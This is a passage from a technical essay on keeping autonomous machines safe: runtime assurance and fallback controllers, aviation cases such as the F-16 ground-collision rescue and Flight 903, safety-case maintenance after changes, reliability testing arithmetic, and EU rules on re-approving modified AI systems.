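Stopping or switching off is not always safe. An aeroplane needs speed to stay in the air, a two-legged robot may fall over if its motors switch off, and a robot supporting a patient must not let go. A car can stop almost anywhere, but it may then be in the way. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) describes how the US road-safety regulator put pressure on developers whose driverless cars had obstructed emergency services. Engineers therefore plan for a "minimum-risk condition", which depends on the machine and its task. A robot might put down its load, back away slowly or hold still while continuing to support a patient.

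Handing control to a person takes time, because the person first needs to know what the machine is doing, what the hazard is, which actions are still available and how much time is left. If a remote operator needs eight seconds to take this in, a robot moving at 2 metres a second will travel 16 metres before the operator can act. A handover suits a delivery robot waiting at a blocked pavement, but a robot about to collide with something needs an automatic response.

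The person must also know that the handover has happened. The pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, the Airbus A300 whose displays reset in 1997, believed the autothrottle was holding their speed at 210 knots. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US transport accident investigator, the autothrottle was not engaged when the aircraft levelled off at 16,000 feet. The speed fell to about 170 knots before the pilots increased the thrust, and the aircraft went out of control. The only signs that they had manual control of the engines were an amber label and the absence of three green bars. On the MD-11, another airliner, a red warning flashes until the pilot presses the disconnect button a second time.

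### Switching before it is too late

The Simplex design allows a machine to use a controller that nobody can fully verify. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. The main controller performs well but has no guarantee, the fallback controller gives up some performance for safety, and a decision module chooses between them. Zheng and colleagues point out that the two controllers do not have to do the same job. For example, the main controller might deliver parcels while the fallback can only brake.

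The decision module has to hand over command while the fallback controller can still keep the machine safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The main controller may therefore keep command only if, from every state the machine might reach before the next check, the fallback controller could still keep it safe.

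Suppose that a robot moves at 2 metres a second, the decision module checks it every 0.5 seconds, and the fallback controller can slow it by 1 metre per second every second (1 m/s²). With speed v, time between checks T and braking a, the distance it needs is:

distance = vT + v² ÷ 2a

The first term is the distance the robot may travel before the next check, which is 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre. The second is its braking distance, 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2 metres. The decision module must therefore switch to the fallback controller if an obstacle is within 3 metres.

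If wear halves the braking, the braking distance doubles to 4 metres and the robot needs 5 metres in total. With the old threshold of 3 metres, it might not start braking until it was 2 metres from a wall, and it would then hit the wall at about 1.4 metres a second. The decision module would have followed its rule exactly. The safety switch itself therefore depends on an up-to-date self-model:

| Condition | Speed | Travel before next check | Braking distance | Distance needed |
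|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes as assessed | 2 m/s | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m |
| Worn brakes | 2 m/s | 1 m | 4 m | 5 m |
| Worn brakes, lower speed | 1.5 m/s | 0.75 m | 2.25 m | 3 m |

The last row shows that the robot could keep the 3-metre threshold by slowing to 1.5 metres a second. More frequent checks would not be enough, because the worn brakes need 4 metres to stop the robot even if it starts braking immediately.

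The calculation also assumes that the main controller cannot speed the robot up between checks. If the robot could accelerate at 1 m/s², it could travel 1.125 metres before the next check and reach 2.5 m/s. With good brakes, it would need another 3.125 metres to stop, for a total of 4.25 metres. Engineers can avoid this problem with a separate speed limiter that the main controller cannot override.

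The robot could measure its braking whenever it stops and use the lowest value that fits the measurements. It makes sense to let the robot increase the threshold by itself, but a few good stops should not be enough for it to reduce the threshold below the distance the assessors approved.

Engineers normally prove before deployment that the fallback controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks at runtime, so even a neural network can serve as the fallback controller. Another option is real-time reachability, in which software repeatedly calculates where the machine could go next. These methods still need an accurate model of the machine, so they would make the same mistake if the model didn't include the worn brakes.

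### The aviation standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM International, sets out requirements for this kind of design, mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM first published it in 2017 and lists the 2021 edition, F3269-21, as active. The standard covers functions that have not gone through the usual aerospace checks, including machine learning and software bought from other industries. A safety monitor watches such a function and can switch to a fallback, which the standard calls a "recovery function".

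The designer sets two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, and crossing the inner one triggers the recovery function. In the braking example, the wall is the outer limit and the 3-metre threshold is the inner one. There are then three possible results:

- The recovery function brings the aircraft back inside the inner limit, and the main function can resume.
- The aircraft stays between the two limits, and the recovery function remains in control.
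- The aircraft crosses the outer limit, which means that the safety system has failed.

The designer must also work out the conditions in which the safety system works, known as its coverage:

coverage = D(recovery) ∩ D(monitor)

D(recovery) is the set of conditions in which at least one recovery function works, D(monitor) is the set in which at least one monitor works, and ∩ means that both must apply. For example, if a drone's monitor works day and night but its emergency landing system needs daylight, the drone has coverage only during the day. Worn brakes also reduce coverage, because the fallback controller can recover from fewer situations.

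ASTM requires designers to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. If the robot in the braking example took an extra 0.2 seconds to detect an obstacle and switch controllers, it would need another 0.4 metres. The limits may change during operation, which would allow for wear, but ASTM warns that recalculated limits can be imprecise and may need an extra margin. ASTM also recommends, but does not require, setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching between controllers.

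A person can act as the recovery function, but that function must be available whenever the monitor selects it. This requirement is hard to meet unless somebody is always ready to take over. ASTM notes that when it wrote the standard, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions. An applicant can use the standard to support a request for certification, but following it does not by itself certify the aircraft.

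### A rescue over Arizona

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The pilot received an automatic voice warning, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times to order a recovery. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

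The US Air Force had begun fitting the system less than two years earlier. Hobbs and colleagues present the rescue as an example of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the main controller. The warnings had no effect because they relied on the pilot being conscious. A handover to the instructor would have been too slow even if the aircraft had allowed it. At the dive's average speed of at least 900 feet a second, the aircraft would have covered 3,000 feet in little more than three seconds.

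One rescue does not establish a success rate, and no learned component was flying the aircraft. The case is still relevant to learned components because the system responds to where the aircraft is heading, regardless of why the pilot or program is steering it there. But a neural network could cause dangerous situations much more often than a trained pilot, and the fallback would have to work each time.

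The published work on neural networks consists mostly of case studies rather than flights or road trials. Mehmood and colleagues applied their method to neural networks controlling groups of F-16s. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the runtime checks provably prevented collisions. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues studied an artificial pancreas and a rover crossing a field of obstacles. Real trials would still have to show that the models allow for actual delays, sensor errors and wear.

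### When the response is worse than the fault

The display reset on Flight 903 shows how a protective response can make an emergency worse. The A300's display computers monitored how fast values such as roll, pitch and airspeed changed. If a value changed too quickly, the computer reset itself and spent several seconds checking whether its data was reliable. After the aircraft stalled, it rolled faster than the limit of 40° a second, so accurate data triggered the reset.

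The captain reported losing the displays for two to three seconds, and the first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest". The aircraft fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously injured. The NTSB letter states that the pilots still had standby instruments for attitude, airspeed and altitude, although Rushby writes that they lost all their instruments. The accident record, NTSB (1997), attributes the upset to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and to recover properly from the stall, rather than to the reset.

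An airliner rolls at 40° a second only when something has gone badly wrong, so if this check rejects a true reading, it will almost always do so when the pilots most need their main displays. In level flight, pilots could probably manage without the displays for a few seconds. Even an extremely low average false-alarm rate could therefore understate the risk.

The NTSB recommended changing the software so that it would not reset during an upset, and warning pilots in the meantime that the displays might go blank. Rushby recommends more broadly that responses be chosen at the level of the whole aircraft. Resetting can be a reasonable response for a display computer that uses only its own data. A system that also used the other instruments could compare the roll rate with a second sensor and keep the display on if the two agreed. If it had no second sensor, it could mark the reading as doubtful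 instead of removing it.

### Learning a replacement or stopping

A robot can also respond to a failing action by learning what the action now does and changing its plans, as Stringer's agent does. This is easiest to defend when further failures would do no harm and the new plan uses only actions that the assessors have already examined. A patrol robot in an empty corridor might meet both conditions. A separate monitor should continue to enforce the safety limits, because what the robot has learned may be wrong.

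When a robot learns from failed attempts, the risk of those attempts counts towards the mission's total. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a collision, and the safety case allows a risk of 2 in 1,000 for the whole mission. A robot that adapts only after four failures would have taken about twice the permitted risk by then. It should stop after two failures at most, and earlier if the rest of the mission also carries a risk. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise recommends limiting repeated recovery attempts, which can add wear, delay and unwanted contact.

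A controlled stop is usually better if a failure could injure someone and the machine can stop safely. The drone that loses an extra 10 metres of height on each manoeuvre should land while it still has height to spare. Learning is easier to justify when the system has no safe way to stop. If an aircraft loses part of a wing, its ordinary controllers may no longer work because their designers assumed an intact wing. An adaptive controller may then offer the best chance of reaching a runway. Rushby would use runtime monitoring to check that the adaptive controller does not violate essential safety properties, such as a limit on the forces on the damaged wing.

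In a design by Phan and colleagues, a fallback controller takes over if the neural network gives a potentially unsafe command, and the network continues training to correct the mistake. This protects the machine during training as long as the fallback controller still works, but it does not show that the retrained network is better in new situations. A more cautious option for a certified robot is to collect the data in service but let engineers test the new network before it takes control.

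### Who may authorise a return to normal?

In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller stays in command permanently after a switch, so a delivery robot that braked for a passing pedestrian would remain under fallback control after the pedestrian had gone. Phan and colleagues therefore add a way to switch back, and ASTM requires the safety monitor to support this too. The conditions for returning should be stricter than those for leaving. If the robot switched in both directions at 3 metres, small errors in the measured distance could make it stop and start repeatedly. It could avoid this by waiting until the path was clear for 4 metres.

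The machine can reasonably decide for itself when to return to normal operation if the cause was temporary and the assessors approved the rule for returning. A robot that brakes for a pedestrian is still within its certified bounds, but if its brakes are worn, somebody has to repair them and test the result. The machine's own report is not enough if the same fault could have damaged the sensors used in the test. A technician can confirm that replacement brakes meet the approved specification. If the replacements are of a different type, whoever is responsible for the certificate has to decide whether it covers them.

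An operator may also overestimate how well its own repair works. Months after Waymo's software fix of June 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles will keep its freeway ban in place until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo therefore can no longer decide on its own when to return to freeways.

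*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo stopped freeway driving in all its markets, although the order covered only California. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the wider pause as voluntary and reports that the company issued a software update a few days later. Waymo could therefore decide that the update was good enough for freeways in Phoenix while California regulators were still waiting for proof.

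## How much of the safety case must be redone after a change?

After a change, engineers need new evidence for every claim that the change could have affected, and ideally for no others. If a robot gets a new battery, they should not have to repeat its obstacle detection tests, unless the battery is heavy enough to tilt the sensor. Engineers call the search for affected claims "change impact analysis".

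*An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) describes several ways a change can damage a safety case. Test results may no longer count because they came from the old version or relied on old assumptions about where the machine would operate. New data may contradict a claim. A claim may also stop making sense, for example because it concerns a removed part.

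### Following the links from a changed part

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Continuous Assurance Framework for managing this work. Its example is a wheeled robot that visits four waypoints in a nuclear store and measures the radiation at each. If the radiation exceeds a threshold, R₁, the robot slows down. If it exceeds a higher threshold, R₂, the robot stops and waits for people to recover it. The robot also ends its mission if its battery charge falls too low.

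Suppose that the charge limit is 20% and a patrol uses 60% of a full charge. The operator then fits a battery that stores a third less energy, so the same patrol uses 90%. Engineers follow the links from the battery to the claims in the safety case and sort them into valid, invalid and uncertain:

| Claim | Effect of the new battery | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The robot slows down when radiation exceeds R₁ | None | Valid |
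| A full patrol leaves at least 20% of the charge | It would leave only 10% | Invalid |
| A 20% charge keeps the radio on until people recover the robot | 20% is now less energy than before | Uncertain |

The uncertain claim has not been refuted, but the old evidence no longer supports it, so someone has to measure how long the radio runs on 20% of the new battery.

Some claims depend on the battery only indirectly. For example, the claim that the robot inspects the whole store every day relies on the claim about a full patrol. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm, GSN-IA, that automates the search for both directly and indirectly affected claims. It takes the old and new models, traces how the difference between them spreads through the system, and follows the recorded links into the safety case. But if nobody has recorded that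 the battery's weight affects the angle of the obstacle sensor, the algorithm will not find the claims about obstacle detection.

### Reopening and closing a claim

In the framework, claims have labels that software can read. One label identifies the runtime monitor that checks the claim, and another estimates the time or effort needed to replace the evidence. Suppose a claim assumes one radiation reading per second. If the monitor detects a gap in the readings, software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the log. A claim also reopens if its calculated confidence score falls below a limit, such as 0.95.

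Engineers then collect the reopened claims, the logs, any incident reports and a list of system changes. They sort the claims and decide whether each invalid or uncertain one needs a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. They prioritize this work by its estimated cost and the claim's importance for safety. To close a claim, they attach the new evidence, change its label from "DeferredEvidence" to "EvidenceProvided" and raise its version number. They may also have to adjust the monitor's limit.

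Abeywickrama and colleagues do not specify how to weigh cost against safety. It makes sense for engineers to start with the cheapest evidence while the robot is out of service, but they should start with the most dangerous gap if it is still working. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) requires the new argument to be complete before the machine does anything the old argument did not cover. It also requires evidence about the tools, so a program that produces proofs at runtime would itself need certification for that purpose.

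Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the design-time phase of their framework. The runtime monitoring, the reopening of claims and the later repair of the safety case are proposals. They modelled the nuclear robot but did not test the framework on a real one.

The implemented part is a program called PRISM2GSN. When an engineer saves a file of formal requirements, the program runs the probabilistic model checker PRISM and rewrites the corresponding part of the safety case with the new results. Engineers still have to add the labels and link the results of a second verification tool by hand.

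Automatic regeneration repeats any mistake in the requirements. According to its description, one of the published requirements guarantees that warning-level radiation always makes the robot enter its slower "Caution" mode. The formula is:

P ≥ 1 [F (radiation = warning ∧ mode = Caution)]

The F means "at some time", so the formula requires only that the two conditions eventually occur together. A robot that ignored the first warning and obeyed the second could satisfy it. PRISM2GSN would recheck the formula after every edit and add the result to the safety case, but an engineer would still have to notice that the formula does not match the description.

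### Why engineers still redo too much

*Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima) reviewed 65 publications from 2000 to 2020 that describe 26 approaches to keeping safety cases up to date. Safety standards require these updates but give no specific method for making them. Engineers in industry were still updating safety cases by hand, which is expensive and leads to errors.

*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a company with hundreds of engineers around the world and more than a million lines of code in its industrial control software. Before changing any code, the engineers must analyse the effects and fill in a report. In it they state, among other things, whether the problem is critical to safety, which functions the change affects and which tests they need to run. These reports form a crucial part of the safety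 case that an outside assessor examines.

Most of the approaches in the review come with software, but the software does only part of the job:

| Feature | Approaches that have it, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Some tool support | 24 |
| Automatic tracing of indirect effects | 8 |
| A numerical estimate of the impact | 2 |
| Specific support for a change in the operating environment | 0 |

The last row describes a serious gap for autonomous systems. When an operator moves the delivery drone from the suburb to the city, no part of the drone changes, so a tool that looks for changed parts has nothing to trace.

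Cârlan and colleagues also found that 17 of the approaches can flag claims that the change did not affect. If a tool flagged 40 claims after an update, only five were affected, and each took two days to check, engineers would spend 70 of the 80 days on false alarms. They could reduce this work by recording more precise links, so that a claim that depends only on a battery's capacity isn't flagged when the battery's colour changes. But precise links take longer to create, and a missing link is more dangerous than an unnecessary one.

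### Confidence that changes during operation

Denney, Pai and Habli introduced the dynamic safety case in 2015. It uses data from the machine in operation to update the confidence in each claim. ENTRUST, the method that reconfigured the simulated underwater vehicle, also combines evidence from before and during operation.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply the idea to a neural network that detects traffic cones. Before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%. In operation, a monitor counts a camera image as a violation if the network misses at least half the cones within a set distance. It then summarises each group of ten images. With r acceptable images and s violations, the uncertainty is 2 ÷ (r + s + 2), as in CUBICS, and the method divides the rest between belief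 and disbelief:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

One violation in ten images gives a belief of 75%, a disbelief of about 8% and an uncertainty of about 17%. The method combines these values with the existing confidence in the claim. A group of images without violations raises the belief slightly, but a violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief.

In a simulation, the network missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden. The belief in the claim fell at once and then recovered slowly. Herd and Heinemann chose this behaviour because a violation may need a prompt response, while a period without violations is only weak evidence of safety. An operator can use the belief to decide when to investigate, but because of this choice, a belief of 90% does not mean a 90% chance that the claim is true.

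The monitor could count missed cones only because the simulator provided the position of every cone. The method also assumes that the groups of images are independent. A car waiting beside one row of cones could record hundreds of nearly identical images, and the uncertainty would shrink as if each group were new evidence. Herd and Heinemann plan to address this in later work.

Larger systems also have practical problems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists an overload of operational data, the computing needed to update arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards and reliable tools.

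### Widening permission in stages

An operator may want to start using a machine before the safety case covers everything the machine could do. Dynamic certification, the system of revisable permissions that Bakirtzis and colleagues propose, is meant for this situation. Engineers alternate between modelling and testing in three stages:

- **Early-phase testing** takes place in a laboratory or another controlled setting. Engineers check that the parts work together and build a model of the machine and its surroundings.
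- **Transitional testing** takes place in realistic conditions under close control. Engineers deliberately look for situations in which the machine fails and use the results to correct the model.
- **Confirmatory testing** takes place in ordinary use, within the permitted uses and places. Engineers monitor the machine closely at first and less closely as they learn how it behaves.

If ordinary use reveals an unexpected failure, engineers can also move the project back a stage by returning to the model, changing the design or withdrawing a permission.

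Suppose the drone's risk of landing on a delivery robot must not exceed 1 in 100,000 per flight. If the drone loses its connection, it has a 1 in 200 chance of landing on a robot. Engineers can leave the probability of a lost connection open in the model, calculate its highest acceptable value, which is 1 in 500, and then test whether the drone meets it. If they find that the drone loses its connection on 1 in 50 city flights, regulators should refuse to approve flights in the city. The designers could respond by making the drone land only on marked roofs, and the engineers would then update the model and test again.

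Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this approach with a simplified model of one drone and one ground robot. They do not show how much testing a regulator should require before widening a permission.

### How many hours without a failure?

A simple calculation gives the minimum amount of testing. Suppose that a machine has a probability p of failing in any hour and that the hours are independent. The chance of no failures in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need a record that a machine with rate p would achieve at most 5% of the time:

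(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small values of p, this gives

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One machine, running day and night | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 billion per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The same rule applies to flights, miles or individual tasks. To show that the drone loses its connection on fewer than 1 in 500 flights, engineers need about 1,500 flights without a lost connection. A single failure raises the requirement from 3 ÷ p to about 4.7 ÷ p, so showing that failures occur less than once per 10,000 hours would take 47,000 hours instead of 30,000.

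The hours must also come from conditions like those of real use, and testers must be able to recognise every failure.

Hours logged before a change may no longer count as evidence of safety, because they came from a different machine. A small correction usually has little effect on reliability, but in the Boeing 777's motion-sensing unit, a change meant to make repairs easier exposed a dangerous bug. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 therefore accepts experience from past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the past.

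This strict rule is hard to combine with frequent updates. If 100 robots run day and night and get new software every week, each version accumulates only 16,800 hours. Even with no failures, that is only enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 5,600 per hour. The operator could never show a rate below 1 in 10,000 per hour, however many years the fleet worked safely.

### Carrying old evidence over

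Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, argue that the strict rule discards useful evidence. Their alternative uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a "prior", a statement of how likely each possible failure rate was before the tests, and updates it with the results. Assessors can rarely justify a complete prior, and an optimistic one could make a dangerous machine look safe. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can support, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

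Suppose that a company wants to show that its driverless car causes fewer than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. Before testing, it has good reasons to be 90% confident that the car meets a much stricter goal of one in 10 billion miles. The least favourable prior has a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than the human rate. The second possibility is the hardest to rule out, because such a car is unacceptable but can easily drive a long way without a fatal event. After n miles without one, the confidence is:

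0.9 × (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 75.5 million miles, compared with 300 million under the 3 ÷ p rule. The entire reduction comes from the 90% belief, so assessors need to examine the reasons for that belief as carefully as the test results. Some such reduction may be necessary, because demonstrating very low accident rates by road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019).

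Now suppose that the car has already driven in one city and the company wants to use it in another. It is 90% confident that the car meets the strict goal in each city, and 95% confident that the car is no less safe in the new city than in the old one. The formula from Salako and colleagues gives the following requirements for 95% confidence that the car beats the human rate in the new city:

| Miles without a fatal event in the old city | Miles needed without one in the new city |
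|---|---|
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

At first, the old miles greatly reduce the testing needed in the new city. But beyond about 460 million miles, a better record in the old city increases the testing needed. A very long record suggests that the car is almost perfect in the old city. The company's stated beliefs still include a 5% chance that the car is less safe in the new city, with no limit on how much less safe. The least favourable case is therefore a car that is almost perfect in the old city and slightly worse than a human driver in the new one, which no number of old miles can rule out.

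The assessors get this result because they have left out a relevant belief, such as how different the two cities could plausibly be, and not because safe driving makes a car more dangerous. If they can support that belief with evidence, they can add it to the calculation.

The number of new miles needed also depends on how confident the company is that the change has not made things worse. If it is only 80% sure, the old miles do not help, and it needs at least 87 million new ones. The same method works for a software update, with the old and new versions in place of the two cities. Assessors can base their confidence on how often similar corrections have made similar systems less reliable. Salako and colleagues warn against trying several ways of expressing the evidence and choosing the one that gives the best result.

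### A simple second channel

Engineers can reduce the testing needed after a change by giving the machine a simple second safety system. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies this design. Littlewood had helped assess an example of it at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two separate systems, or channels, can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The second channel is much simpler and does not depend on software.

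If two complex channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, it would be wrong to conclude that both fail together only once in a million. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the second channel. Because it is so simple, it may be "perfect", meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. Let a be the probability that the main channel fails on a demand and b the probability that the second channel is imperfect. Then:

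chance that both fail on a demand ≤ a × b

The reasoning has three steps:

1. If the second channel is perfect, the system cannot fail. A failure therefore requires both an imperfect second channel and a failure of the main one.
2. The calculation assumes the worst about an imperfect second channel, which is that it fails whenever the main channel does.
3. Whether the second channel is perfect does not vary from one demand to the next. Learning that it is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether the main channel will fail this time, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

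The third step treats a and b as known numbers, but assessors have to estimate them. If the main channel fails in testing, they may suspect that the designers misunderstood the safety requirement, which would cast doubt on the second channel too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for causes that could defeat both channels, such as a shared sensor or a wrong requirement:

chance of failure ≤ C + a × b

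They give plausible values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for a and 1 in 100 for b. The total is then about 2 in 100,000. Reducing a or b would not bring the total below 1 in 100,000, because C alone is that large.

Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* develops another way to handle the assessors' uncertainty. If assessors are 95% confident that a is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that b is too, they can be at least 85% confident that a × b is below 1 in 100 million, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%.

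The formula also shows which evidence a change affects:

| Change | What engineers must re-establish |
|---|---|
| New software in the main channel | a |
| New design of the second channel | b |
| New shared sensor or safety requirement | C, and probably a and b |

If only the main channel changes, about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure are enough to support a value of 1 in 1,000 for a. Testing the whole system to show a failure rate below 2 in 100,000 would take about 150,000 such demands. The reduction in testing depends on the two channels being truly separate, because an update to the main channel that also changed the data reaching the second one could invalidate b.

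The value of b comes mainly from analysis and proof, and a single failure of the second channel shows that the channel is imperfect. A neural network known to miss some failures therefore cannot serve as the second channel. For example, the progress probe for robot arms missed 36% of failures in its tests, so its b is 1 and the formula gives no benefit.

### Monitors and false alarms

A monitor differs from the second channel at Sizewell because it watches a system that works continuously, and it cannot do that system's job. When it raises an alarm, something else has to take over or bring the machine to a safe state. Littlewood and Rushby therefore calculate failures per hour instead of failures per demand:

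undetected failures per hour ≤ M + F × b

F is the failure rate of the main system, b is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and M is the rate of failures caused by parts that the two share. If the main system fails once in 10,000 hours and b is 1 in 1,000, then F × b is 1 in 10 million per hour. M may be much larger if the monitor uses the same camera as the main system.

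The monitor also creates a new risk because it can raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor has a fault that would make it raise a false alarm every 1,000 hours. The expected rate of false alarms is then 1 in a million per hour, ten times the rate of undetected failures in the previous example. If shared causes are negligible, false alarms add less risk than undetected failures only if each one does less than a tenth as much harm.

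This condition is easy to meet for a fuel warning, since the pilots can check the tanks. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor on the Airbus A340 should have checked the fuel distribution, which would have revealed the problem early with little risk of false alarms. Blanking the pilots' displays during a stall, as happened on American Airlines Flight 903, is far more harmful. Even a very small b would not have helped there, because the monitor correctly implemented a bad rule.

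A change to the machine can make a good rule wrong in the same way. If a drone's monitor treats fast turns as sensor errors and the operator fits more powerful motors, normal turns may start to trigger it. The monitor's code is unchanged and its proof is still valid, but engineers have to test the turn-rate limit again.

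## When does the law require a changed system to be approved again?

Engineers use change impact analysis to decide which evidence to renew, but the law determines whether they also need a new approval. No single law covers every autonomous system, though most rules use a similar test. An approval normally remains valid after a change that it already allowed for. For any other change, the maker needs a new assessment if the change is substantial, which usually means it creates a hazard, increases a risk or gives the machine a new purpose.

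In the European Union, this test comes from the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank study, describes two ways in which the guide limits the work. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and even after a substantial modification the maker need not repeat tests of anything the change left alone. The test gives these results for three common changes:

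| Change | Did the approval allow for it? | Is a new assessment needed? |
|---|---|---|
| An identical brake replaces a worn one | Yes, as maintenance | No |
| An update changes how the robot detects people | Only if the maker described such updates in advance | If not, it depends on the effect on safety |
| The robot keeps learning in use | Only within limits set in advance | Yes, if it goes beyond them and safety may suffer |

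Replacing the brake is a simple case only because the new part is identical. A cheaper brake that stops the robot in 0.8 metres instead of 0.5 changes the design, even though it does the same job.

An update can be substantial even if it improves average performance. For example, an update might raise the share of pedestrians a robot detects from 95% to 97% but lower the share of wheelchair users it detects from 95% to 88%. The robot would then miss 12% of wheelchair users instead of 5%, which more than doubles their risk of going undetected.

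A robot that learns continuously has no release date on which to apply the test, so its maker has to state beforehand what may change and by how much. Something also has to detect when the robot reaches those limits.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain products and systems for listed purposes such as managing critical infrastructure. A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

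*Article 43*, the European Commission's online text of the provision, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same user keeps the system. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider (usually the maker) determined them in advance and documented them at the initial assessment. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

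Providers can therefore decide how much future change to include in the first assessment. Including more means fewer later reassessments but requires more evidence at the start. An assessor can test a specific description, such as "the detection threshold may vary between 0.4 and 0.6", at both ends of the range and in between, but has no way to check one as vague as "the model may improve over time".

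For most of the listed purposes, including critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the new conformity assessment itself. Products such as surgical robots follow the procedure in the product law that covers them, which may require an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body.

The rule also applies to each system separately. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates each patient's surgical risk. A second system uses the rating to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it as planned, and its ratings become more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems were validated with ratings that had a different meaning, so they may now perform worse, although nobody has substantially modified any of the three.

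### Postponed deadlines

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 43 itself, but that article has little to apply to until the high-risk classification and requirements take effect. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

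A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the new date may also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A surgical robot first sold in July 2028 could stay on sale for years under the old rules. Under Recital 177 of the AI Act, a "significant" design change is equivalent to a substantial modification, so small repairs should not end the exemption. A major safety improvement might end it, which gives the maker a reason to delay the improvement.

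### Machinery and "self-evolving" behaviour

The European Union's Omnibus also changed which law applies to most factory, warehouse and delivery robots. These robots are machinery, and most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, as was already the case for cars and aircraft. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect some of the AI Act's rules, including those on risk management, monitoring in service and reporting serious incidents. They do not have to reflect Article 43, so whether a changed robot needs reassessment will depend on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification.

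Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* gives 20 January 2027 as the date when that regulation starts to apply, without a transitional period. The 2006 Machinery Directive applies until then. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

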